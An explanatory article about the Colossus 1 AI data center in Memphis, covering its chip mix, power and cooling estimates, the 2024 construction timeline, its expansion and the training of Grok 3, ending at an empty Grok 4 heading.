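# The Colossus 1 Data Center in Memphis, from xAI's Construction to Anthropic's Lease

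## What Colossus 1 is and how its size is measured

Colossus 1 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, whose specialised chips train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road. xAI built it in 2024 to train its Grok models. The rocket maker SpaceX has owned the site's chips since it acquired xAI in February 2026. Under a May 2026 agreement, Anthropic, a rival AI developer, uses all of the site's computing capacity for its Claude models. The site holds between 220,000 and 230,000 Nvidia GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel.

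Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop AI models. Its main product is Grok, a family of models and a chatbot built into the social network X. SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002 and still leads, launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, treats the purchase as a transaction between entities under common control. Anthropic develops Claude, which competes with Grok, and gets much of its computing capacity through agreements with other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

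xAI's business has changed names since the acquisition. It announced the Anthropic deal as SpaceXAI and has used the name SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, since October 2026. SpaceX.AI LLC is another name for the same subsidiary. "Colossus" also has more than one meaning. In the prospectus, COLOSSUS means only the Paul R. Lowry Road site, and COLOSSUS II means the newer data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. Other writers use "Colossus" for the whole group. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that Anthropic has access to roughly 325,000 GPUs, but that figure covers several data centers and is not the size of Colossus 1.

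### What is in the building

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It contains chips, a network that connects them, a power supply and a cooling system. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a non-AI data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

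Designers pack the chips this tightly so that data can move quickly between them, but the chips then produce more heat than air can efficiently remove. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. The operator can release the heat there with a cooling tower, which evaporates some water, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over refrigerator coils. Colossus 1 has had both, but by February 2026 all the chillers had been removed or disconnected, leaving only cooling towers in use, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site's entry in a public directory.

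How much the network matters depends on what the chips are computing. Training is the computation that creates a model. The software runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly, makes the adjustment, and repeats the process many times. When a company spreads training over 100,000 chips, each chip handles some of the examples or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next round can start. Chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest chip or network link, and a small delay recurs in every round.

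Training is simpler in a single data center. Epoch AI notes that links between data centers add points of failure. They also add latency, the delay before data sent from one machine reaches another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had problems with both latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites.

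Inference means running a finished model to answer users. A large model may need several chips at once, usually within a server or a rack. But one user's question doesn't have to wait for another's, so an operator can divide the load among groups of chips of different ages and in different cities. Distance from the user hardly matters. In Epoch AI's example, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York, while a model that writes 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

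Colossus 1 seems to have been used for both training and inference. In a post of 22 July 2025, reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Musk wrote that Colossus 1 was being used to train Grok and that outside cloud providers handled inference. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic promises more capacity for paying Claude subscribers, which suggests inference, though the announcement doesn't rule out training.

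### Chips, megawatts and H100-equivalents

Counting GPUs is the simplest way to measure a data center's size, but it is crude because it counts old and new chips equally. Colossus 1 has two generations of Nvidia chips. According to Musk, it has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, both from the Hopper generation, and 30,000 "GB200s" from the later Blackwell generation.

Industry sources who give a number of GB200s usually mean single GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the directory entry for Colossus 1 lists the site's 30,000 GB200s as 30,000 B200s. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that combines two B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs, with one general-purpose processor. By that definition, 30,000 GB200s would contain 60,000 GPUs, and the site would have 260,000 in total.

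IT power, in megawatts, is the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw at full load. It leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI estimates how the layers build up in a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems:

- Servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs inside them, since they also contain other processors, memory and connections.
- All the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers.
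- The whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment.

These factors multiply to 2.44, so each watt of GPU power requires about two and a half watts of supply. Correct power figures for the same building can therefore differ widely, depending on what they measure. The directory entry lists Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts of IT power. At the standard ratio of 1.4, the whole site's peak would be about 476 megawatts, though the true ratio varies with the cooling system.

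An H100-equivalent expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI takes each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic from Nvidia's data sheets, multiplies it by the number of chips, adds up the results and divides by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For Colossus 1 the sum is 5.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and the division gives about 276,000. By type of chip, the conversion looks like this:

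| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
| H200 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| B200 (in GB200 systems) | 30,000 | about 2.5 | about 76,000 |
| Total | 230,000 | 1.2 on average | about 276,000 |

The Blackwell chips make up 13 percent of the total by number but provide more than a quarter of the computing speed. They also do more computing per watt, since each is two and a half times as fast as a Hopper chip and uses about one and a half times the power. In Epoch AI's timeline, adding them raises IT power from 278 to 340 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, compared with 1.4 for each Hopper chip.

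The unit measures theoretical peak speed, which real programs do not reach. It also ignores memory, the main difference between an H200 and an H100. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because most training of leading models uses it, but it expects inference to use lower-precision formats more often. The conversion rate of 2.5 may therefore not hold for chips serving Claude's users.

### How Epoch AI arrives at its figures

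For most data centers nobody outside the companies knows the chip count, so Epoch AI starts from what it can see. It buys satellite images and looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. It searches permit files, because generators and gas turbines normally need air-quality permits that state their capacity. From the size of the cooling equipment, and the number of fans on it, it estimates how much heat the site can remove, then applies this formula:

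IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat that does not come from the computers. Where the chip count is known, a second formula runs the other way:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts the chip-based estimate more than the one from its cooling model. The cooling model can in principle be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. Its results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values, but Epoch had used some of those values to tune the model. Across all its sites, Epoch expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 1, that range would be about 243 to 476 megawatts.

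Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had confused air-cooled condensers with cooling towers. That figure was unrealistic for a building of its size. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch publishes its methodology but does not explain how to analyse the images.

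Colossus 1 is easier to measure than most data centers because Musk gave the chip mix. Epoch AI lists his posts as a source, along with a disclosure by the electricity provider, a gas turbine permit, an environmental group's appeal against that permit and Anthropic's announcement. The power estimates scale with the number of chips, from 139 megawatts for the first 100,000 Hopper GPUs to exactly twice that for 200,000. This suggests that the chip formula produced the main figures and the other evidence served as a check. If so, the figure of 276,000 H100-equivalents is a conversion of Musk's numbers and cannot independently confirm them.

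The visible equipment affects the timeline in one place. Epoch's estimate drops to 268 megawatts and 209,000 H100-equivalents in September and October 2025, then returns to its earlier level in November. Images from September and October showed that some chillers were gone and a third substation was not yet in service. Most likely, the chips stayed in place and Epoch lowered its estimate of how much the site could cool and power.

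The directory's capital cost figure of $12.9 billion has less evidence behind it. Epoch AI gets it by multiplying the site's 0.34 gigawatts of IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, a rate it applies to every site. The rate doesn't adjust for builders who start with an existing factory.

### Reconciling the published figures

The GPU counts are company statements. Musk gave the figure of 230,000 in July 2025. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 of "over 220,000" GPUs and "more than 300 megawatts", and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) repeats the GPU count. This is weak confirmation, since Anthropic presumably got the number from its supplier. The 340 megawatts and the 276,000 H100-equivalents are Epoch's estimates.

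"Over 220,000" and "more than 300" are minimums, so they are compatible with 230,000 and 340. Neither company explained the difference in its announcement, but rounding down would be enough to account for it, and Epoch AI regards the numbers as roughly consistent. With only 220,000 chips, the site would total about 266,000 H100-equivalents if the missing 10,000 were Hopper chips and about 251,000 if they were Blackwell chips.

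Anthropic did not specify what its 300 megawatts cover. Epoch AI presumes the figure is IT power, and the chip counts fit that reading better. Together, 190,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips would draw about 326 megawatts, which is close to that figure. If 300 megawatts supplied the whole facility, the ratio of 1.4 would leave about 214 megawatts for the computers, enough for about 154,000 Hopper chips.

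### Owner, operator and user

xAI originally owned the chips at Colossus 1, operated the building, and used the computing capacity. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported, but Musk remained in control. The May agreement changed who uses the capacity, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the chip owner and Anthropic as the user.

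The wording of the deal fits that division. SpaceXAI agreed to "provide access to Colossus 1". A commenter in cachecow's online discussion *SpaceX S-1* quotes the prospectus's term for the contracts, "Cloud Services Agreements". Under such a contract, the customer pays to use computers that the supplier still owns and normally runs. Press accounts speak of renting or leasing, which is accurate as long as it isn't taken to mean that Anthropic took over the building. Four weeks after the announcement, SpaceX still described the site to investors as "our flagship data center".

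Satellite images cannot show that a data center's user has changed. Companies often keep such arrangements secret, Epoch AI notes, and outsiders know of this one because both parties announced it. The image from 15 June 2026 showed no major changes to the data center since February. In its entry for 1 June, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had begun to use the site, because Anthropic had said it would have access "within the month".

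## From vacant factory to 100,000 GPUs, March to September 2024

xAI chose Memphis because a suitable building already stood there. The company wanted 100,000 H100s working together to train its next model, Grok 3, and suppliers told it that a data center of that size would take 18 to 24 months. At that pace "losing is a certainty", Musk said when he presented Grok 3 in February 2025. Putting up a building would also have taken too long, so xAI looked for a factory that was vacant but in good condition, as NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer* reports. Musk's own target was six months, according to Podex, an online summary of a talk he gave in June 2025. He split the job into four problems: a building, power, cooling and networking.

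On 10 March 2024 Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the region's business association, pitched the city to Musk by video call while attending a conference in Austin, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. Musk reportedly chose Memphis over seven or eight other sites that month, after about a week's thought. xAI has since dated its decision to build its own data center to April 2024, according to the fan site TeslaMagz. Musk probably chose the location in March, with the company committing to the project a few weeks later.

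The plant has 785,000 square feet of floor space, roughly 13 football fields, on about 217 acres. Electrolux opened it in 2012 and closed it in 2020, though Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI to build US' most advanced supercomputer in Memphis, TN* puts the closure in 2022. The property company Phoenix Investors then bought it for $35 million and leased it to xAI. The plant came with a cooling tower, air conditioning and heavy electrical feeds, and the site had room to expand by another 580 acres.

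Tennessee gave $97 million towards the original factory, and Electrolux received a 75 percent cut in local property tax for 15 years, according to the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025). The site already had a 20-inch water main and a 16-inch gas main. The electrical substation next door could immediately supply only 8 megawatts, about a twentieth of what 100,000 GPUs need, so the gas main soon became important.

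### Who knew, and what Memphis offered

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on 5 June 2024. By then satellite images had shown work on the site for six weeks, and Musk had toured the plant with Townsend the Saturday before, as Calkins recounts in *Elon Musk is great news for Memphis*. Yet the chamber's press release, *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), describes a plan still "pending approval" by the local development agency, by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, and by other authorities. At the press conference Townsend declined to identify the building, citing "global security concerns".

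The chamber, Mayor Paul Young and representatives of the two utilities knew about the project before it was announced. MLGW officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Council members learned of it the night before the announcement or that day, and Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the site, heard about it on the evening news, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The same article says the news surprised environmental agencies. That fits poorly with the chamber's press release, in which the county mayor credits his health department and planning office with "a significant role".

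No elected body had to approve the project. The land already had industrial zoning, and xAI did not ask for tax incentives, which would have required a public review, as ProPublica explains. MLGW's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) record a speaker's complaint on 17 July that neither MLGW's board nor the city council had a say, while TVA's board did.

Memphis therefore offered xAI speed and confidentiality more than money. The chamber says its staff found solutions and partners in under three weeks, and it later assigned five people to what it calls "round-the-clock concierge service" for the company. MLGW offered up to a million gallons of water a day, access to the gas main, and electricity at ordinary commercial rates. It also planned to add circuit breakers to the old substation to raise its capacity to 50 megawatts by 1 August.

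xAI wanted 150 megawatts. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* sets four conditions for the other 100:

- TVA's board had to approve the supply.
- xAI had to join a demand response program, under which large customers cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, typically for two to four hours a few times a year.
- A transmission line needed $1.7 million of improvements.
- The site needed a new substation.

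Who paid for the upgrades is disputed. MLGW says that xAI covered all of them and that it had no capital costs itself. But its chief executive told the city council that xAI would recover the new substation's cost of about $24 million through a monthly "margin allowance", WREG reported. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, called such credits a subsidy from ordinary customers, according to Data Center Dynamics. Both descriptions can be accurate, since xAI paid first and MLGW agreed to repay it over time.

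### The build, step by step

In Epoch AI's timeline, construction starts on 24 April 2024, when a satellite image shows a new road on the site. For about ten weeks, crews worked on the building and its services, laying large water pipes and installing heavy power cables. The first racks of computers probably arrived in early July.

Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) has the best description of the interior. Supermicro sponsored Kennedy's tour and Musk's team approved it, so the article covers Supermicro's equipment and leaves some details vague. Each Supermicro rack holds eight servers with eight H100s each, or 64 GPUs. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs, and the building has four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. If Dell's racks hold the same number, the whole cluster needed about 1,560 racks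 and 12,500 servers.

A unit at the bottom of each rack transfers heat from the liquid coolant to the building's water. Fans still cool the smaller parts, such as memory, but the hot air leaves through a radiator in the rack's rear door, which also transfers its heat to the water. Because each rack removes its own heat, xAI did not need the huge air-handling plant that a hall of this size would otherwise require. It still needed chillers quickly, and by Musk's account it used a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

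The network had to connect 100,000 GPUs so that they could work as one machine. xAI used Ethernet, the technology behind ordinary office networks, rather than InfiniBand, a specialised alternative that many supercomputers use. Each server has eight GPUs, each with its own network card and 400-gigabit-per-second link, and a ninth link connects the server's main processors to a separate network. The GPU network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the second server's main processors.

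On an Ethernet network of this size, streams of data collide when they take the same link, which slows training. Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches and cards steer traffic around the busy links. According to Nvidia (2024), Colossus sustained 95 percent of its possible data throughput, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet. Nvidia sells the equipment and published no outside test alongside those numbers. Even so, Kennedy could not open a server during his visit because the machines were busy training, so the network evidently worked.

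Rapid swings in power demand were a less familiar problem. During training, GPUs draw full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results, and they all switch between the two at the same time. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) describe loads that go from full to nearly idle in fractions of a second, and note that Meta had already had this problem on a cluster of 24,000 H100s. In August 2024, Musk said that power use at Memphis swung by 10 to 20 megawatts. To smooth the swings, xAI put Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, between the power supply and the computers.

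Engineers then had to find faults in the assembled system. R&D World lists mismatched firmware, bad cables and occasional memory errors from flipped transistors.

Training began at about 4:20 a.m. on 22 July. In a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2024), Musk mentioned "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". The design called for that many, but far fewer were running. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at around 32,000, according to Data Center Dynamics. Epoch AI's estimate for 11 August is lower, at 25,000 GPUs and 35 megawatts of IT power, which would be one full hall. Its next entry, for 2 September, lists 100,000 GPUs and 139 megawatts.

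Epoch's two figures imply that xAI added 75,000 GPUs in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day. Crews more likely installed many of them earlier and then waited for power and cooling. The September entry has the same date as Musk's announcement and presumably relies on it.

### What "122 days" and "19 days" measure

The 122-day figure comes from Musk's post of 2 September 2024, reproduced by Fortune (2024). He wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online "this weekend" and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days". Counting back 122 days from that Labor Day weekend, 31 August to 2 September, gives a start between 1 and 3 May.

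Musk did not name the event he was counting from. The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Says He Has Built World's Most Powerful AI Supercomputer* takes it to be the start of construction, and Nvidia applies the figure to the computer and its supporting facility together. The road in Epoch AI's image is about a week older than the start date the figure implies, but xAI may have counted from the start of work inside the building. The figure leaves out the search for a site and the negotiations, which began at least seven weeks earlier. The choice of Memphis was announced in June, which Fortune mistakenly gives as the date xAI made it.

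*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) says that xAI erected the cluster "from scratch" in 122 days. xAI did build the computer from scratch in that time, but housed it in a vacant factory that was already standing.

Nvidia counts the 19 days from when the first rack rolled onto the floor to when training began, though this definition is seldom quoted. If training began on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July. The number became famous through a podcast in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the work "superhuman", and retellings applied it to more of the project. Mann's *Jensen Huang Hails Elon Musk and xAI for Building an AI Supercomputer* says xAI built the whole supercomputer in 19 days. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days* counts from the "concept" phase and misidentifies the chips, which were H100s in the original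 cluster. Another version says xAI took 19 days to go from the idea to being ready to start construction.

The 19 days cannot cover the whole period from concept to training, because 89 days passed between the new road and the first training run. Counting them as preparation for construction conflicts with Nvidia's definition, and the shortest recorded gap, from the March video call to the April road, is 45 days. In 19 days, xAI installed enough GPUs to start training, perhaps a third or a quarter of the 100,000.

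### Could all 100,000 GPUs run at once?

The 100,000 GPUs probably could not have run at full load on the power known to be available on 2 September. Epoch AI's figure of 139 megawatts covers only the computing equipment. MLGW expected the site to peak at 150 megawatts, and outside experts estimated 155, according to 3DTested.

The grid supplied a fraction of that. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) lists 8 megawatts of immediate capacity, 50 by 1 August, and a 150-megawatt substation in 2025. It is unclear whether the site ever drew 50 megawatts. 3DTested reports that MLGW finished the upgrade over the summer, but a later MLGW fact sheet lists 8 megawatts from the old substation and 142 from the new one.

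Gas generators on trailers made up part of the difference. In July the site had 14, at 2.5 megawatts each. With the grid's 8 megawatts, that made 43 megawatts, which Tom's Hardware calculated was enough for about 32,000 H100s with some limits on their power. Michigan Public counted at least 18 generators by early September; 18 of the same size would have produced 45 megawatts. The Southern Environmental Law Center estimated that the generators could power 50,000 homes, which is about 75 megawatts at the rate MLGW used for xAI's demand.

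The total supply was then between 53 and 125 megawatts, enough to run only 38,000 to 90,000 GPUs at full power, even with nothing set aside for cooling. This estimate isn't conclusive, because there may have been more generators than visitors counted, and operators can cap each chip's power to run more of them at once. But it makes it doubtful that Musk's post was literally true, though xAI may well have had 100,000 GPUs installed, connected and tested in turn by Labor Day.

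Semafor reported in the last week of September that xAI had just brought all 100,000 GPUs online at the same time, citing people with knowledge of the matter. The sources are anonymous, but they had little reason to give a later date than Musk did, so late September is the better date for the complete cluster.

### What xAI shortened and what it postponed

xAI used an existing factory, so it skipped the longest stage of a normal project, which is building the shell. Standard racks with built-in cooling shortened the installation. Kennedy, who visited twice, also credits a surge of specialists from many suppliers working side by side. xAI did not have to wait for a public vote, because it had no incentives to negotiate and needed no rezoning.

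The permanent power supply came later. Data centers of this size normally wait years for a grid connection. TVA's board approved xAI's request only in November 2024 (Louisville Public Media, 2024), two months after the cluster went online, and MLGW was still working on the original request in January 2025 (Mathews, 2025). The new substation began to supply the site on 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Until then, temporary gas turbines, which at first had no air permits, supplied most of the power. xAI also put off permanent cooling and a plant to recycle wastewater.

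How fast the project was therefore depends on where one starts and stops counting:

| End point | Days from the video call, 10 March 2024 | Days from the first visible work, 24 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First training run, 22 July 2024 | 134 | 89 |
| Musk's announcement, 2 September 2024 | 176 | 131 |
| All GPUs running together, about 27 September 2024 | 201 | 156 |
| 150 megawatts from the grid, 1 May 2025 | 417 | 372 |

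The suppliers estimated 18 to 24 months, or roughly 550 to 730 days. xAI took about a quarter of that time, measured to late September. But the suppliers' estimate presumably included a permanent power supply, and by that standard the project took a year or slightly more, still at least four months less than the lower estimate. xAI saved most of the time by using the computers before the electrical work was complete.

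Other comparisons are less precise. Huang's "four years" appears to cover planning as well as installation, while Nvidia's press release says only that systems of this size can take "many months to years". Outsiders had expected a slower build. The Information reported in May 2024 that the supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. In mid-June, The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) reported that xAI might finish eight to 12 months sooner.

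### What it cost

Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $5.3 billion for the 100,000-GPU stage and $1.3 billion for the 25,000 GPUs running in August. Epoch calculated both figures from a flat rate per gigawatt, so they don't show what xAI spent. In June 2024 Townsend spoke of a "multibillion-dollar investment" and said xAI was still calculating the details. xAI had reported raising $6 billion in May, as the work got under way. By Epoch's estimate, buying everything for the 100,000-GPU stage outright would have used most of that.

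The recorded local costs are much smaller. The new substation, the transmission line and the $760,000 upgrade of the old substation add up to about $26.5 million, half a percent of Epoch's total. Phoenix Investors had paid $35 million for the entire factory, less than one percent of that total. With so much money tied up in the computers, xAI had a strong reason to pay for rented generators and chillers instead of leaving the GPUs idle until the substation was ready.

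## Expansion and the training of Grok, September 2024 to early 2026

xAI began to enlarge Colossus 1 as soon as the first 100,000 GPUs were in place. In the same September post Musk announced that the number would double to 200,000, as Fortune reported. Nvidia wrote later in 2024 that xAI was already "in the process of doubling" the machine. The site gained chips in two more steps, the second in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates the stages as follows:

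| Date | Chips on site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | 100,000 | $5.3 billion |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 278 MW | 200,000 | $10.5 billion |
| 22 July 2025 | the same, plus 30,000 GB200s | 340 MW | 276,000 | $12.9 billion |
| 17 September 2025 | probably unchanged | 268 MW | 209,000 | $10.2 billion |
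| 7 November 2025 | unchanged | 340 MW | 276,000 | $12.9 billion |

The February date for reaching 200,000 GPUs is approximate. On 17 February xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", and Epoch bases its date for the full 200,000 on a rough one from Musk. Two days later xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) mentioned "our 200,000 GPU cluster". But SiliconANGLE (2025), also citing xAI, reports that the number passed 200,000 only in May. xAI's web page about the site, *Our gigafactory of compute*, gives both 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs, and describes them all as H100s. At least 150,000 chips were therefore working in mid-February, and the rest may have followed at any time up to May.

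According to the same web page, xAI doubled the machine in 92 days. Counted from Musk's announcement of the first 100,000 GPUs on 2 September, the 92 days would have ended on 3 December, but xAI's timeline puts full scale in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. If groundbreaking was on 1 May 2024, the machine reached full scale on 1 February, and the 92 days must have started around 1 November. On that dating, full scale came 152 days after Musk's announcement, so the second half took longer than the 122 days xAI gives for the first.

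Epoch calculates capital costs at a flat rate per gigawatt, so its estimate falls by $2.7 billion in September 2025 even though xAI had not recovered any money. The same method gives a cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent for the Blackwell chips added in July, compared with $52,500 for the Hopper chips. This difference reflects only that Blackwell does more computing per watt.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data center for almost ten months. It overtook a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, in September 2024 and lost the lead on 23 June 2025 to New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Even with the 30,000 GB200s, Colossus 1 stayed slightly below New Carlisle's 300,000 H100-equivalents. Later in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still called Colossus 1 the "largest fully operational, single-coherent cluster", excluding Google. That category is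 narrower, and SemiAnalysis may not have counted New Carlisle as a single operational cluster.

### Why the site has three kinds of chip

xAI bought what Nvidia could deliver at each date. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, according to the website gentic.news, the same month in which Musk probably settled on Memphis. Chips that Nvidia had only just announced could not fill a building that summer. The H100 had been on sale since 2022, and Nvidia's suppliers were already making it in bulk.

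xAI next added H200s, which have the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. They fit into the same kind of server, so xAI could extend the cluster without redesigning it. Lockwood records a plan to use only H200s in the second half of the cluster. Of the 100,000 chips added, 50,000 were H200s and the rest were H100s. xAI has not explained the change, though a shortage of H200s would account for it.

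By mid-2025 Nvidia was shipping Blackwell systems, and xAI added 30,000 of the new chips. It kept the older ones, which it had bought within the previous year for billions of dollars and which still provided almost three quarters of the site's computing speed.

The GB200s are faster than the Hopper chips and also connect more GPUs at high speed. A Hopper server holds eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, at 450 gigabytes a second in each direction. A GPU that needs data from another server has to use its 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, a ninth of the NVLink speed. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs at twice the Hopper speed, so many more GPUs can exchange data without using the slower network.

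| | H100 server | H200 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs connected by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 141 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory within the connected group | 0.64 TB | 1.1 TB | 13.8 TB |

The last row matters most for large models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of July 2025, has 1.7 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. xAI has not published the architecture, so this figure is uncertain. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill 1.7 terabytes. Holding them takes three H100 servers or two H200 servers, with the slow links in between, but only nine of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack.

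Both types of rack use liquid cooling, but the Blackwell racks need more of it. Epoch counts 1.4 kilowatts for each Hopper chip and 2.1 for each Blackwell chip, including a share of the network, so a 64-GPU Hopper rack accounts for about 90 kilowatts and a 72-GPU Blackwell rack for about 150. Nvidia designed the GB200 rack as a single liquid-cooled unit, while the Hopper racks in Memphis hold separate servers that still use fans to cool the smaller parts. The 30,000 GB200s would fill about 417 racks, and the Hopper chips would fill about 3,100 if the second half of the cluster used the same layout as the first.

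A training job that uses all three kinds of chip has to allow for the slowest. Constantin lists mismatched chips among SpaceX's later problems with the site.

### The cooling refit of autumn 2025

The mobile chillers that xAI had brought in for the first phase were quick to install but expensive to run because their compressors use a lot of electricity. A cooling tower needs power only for pumps and fans, so replacing chillers with towers leaves more of a fixed electricity supply for the computers but uses more water.

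xAI made the exchange while the building was in use. Satellite images in Epoch AI's entry show large cooling towers going in by 17 September 2025, and on 19 October construction was still going on beside them and in the yard of the third electrical substation. For those two months Epoch therefore lowered its estimate of what the site could support, by about a fifth in power and a quarter in speed.

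Removing chips would not explain the lower figures. If xAI had removed all 30,000 GB200s, the site would have returned to its February level of 278 megawatts and 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's autumn figures show fewer megawatts but more H100-equivalents than that, and no single type of chip accounts for the difference.

Epoch assumed the recovery in November, restoring its higher figures from 7 November because the third substation "was expected to power the building in Fall". The image that confirms the work is from 11 February 2026 and shows cables running from the substation to the building and no chillers in use. Full capacity could have returned at any time between late October and that date. It may also never have fallen, since an operator can keep old equipment running until its replacement is ready, and xAI did not report switching off any chips.

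### Grok 3

xAI trained two generations of its main model at Colossus 1. Both went through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, and software that can check the answers rewards the successful attempts. The usual measure of the work involved is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

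Musk said that pretraining Grok 3 had taken ten times as much computation as pretraining Grok 2. In *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used the first 100,000 H100s. *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives a figure of 200,000 GPUs, but most of the second 100,000 very likely arrived too late for pretraining. xAI may have used them for reinforcement learning, which was still under way when it released the model in February 2025.

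Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok 2, a ratio of 15. Epoch worked from the training time, the hardware available and statements by xAI and Musk, so its figure is only partly independent of theirs. A separate number allows a rough check. Grok 3 reportedly took about 200 million GPU-hours, according to R&D World. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 would do 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in that time:

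200 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷

Epoch's estimate is about a third of this peak, which is plausible because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The two numbers are consistent, but both are probably based on the same statements by xAI.

Grok 3's 200 million GPU-hours would take 100,000 GPUs 2,000 hours, or 83 days. If all the GPUs had started together in late September 2024, the job would have kept the entire cluster busy until shortly before Christmas.

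Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of Grok 3's total, though it is less sure of the GPT-4o figure. xAI described the advantage in its announcement as "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models".

When Grok 3 launched, an early version ranked first in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, with a score of 1402. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, xAI reported 75.4 percent for Grok 3 without its reasoning mode, compared with 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.6 percent for GPT-4o. Grok 3 was slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.0 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

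With reasoning switched on, Grok 3 scored 93.3 percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, held a week earlier. xAI had the model answer each question 64 times and counted the most common answer, which gave a higher score than a single attempt would have.

### Grok 4

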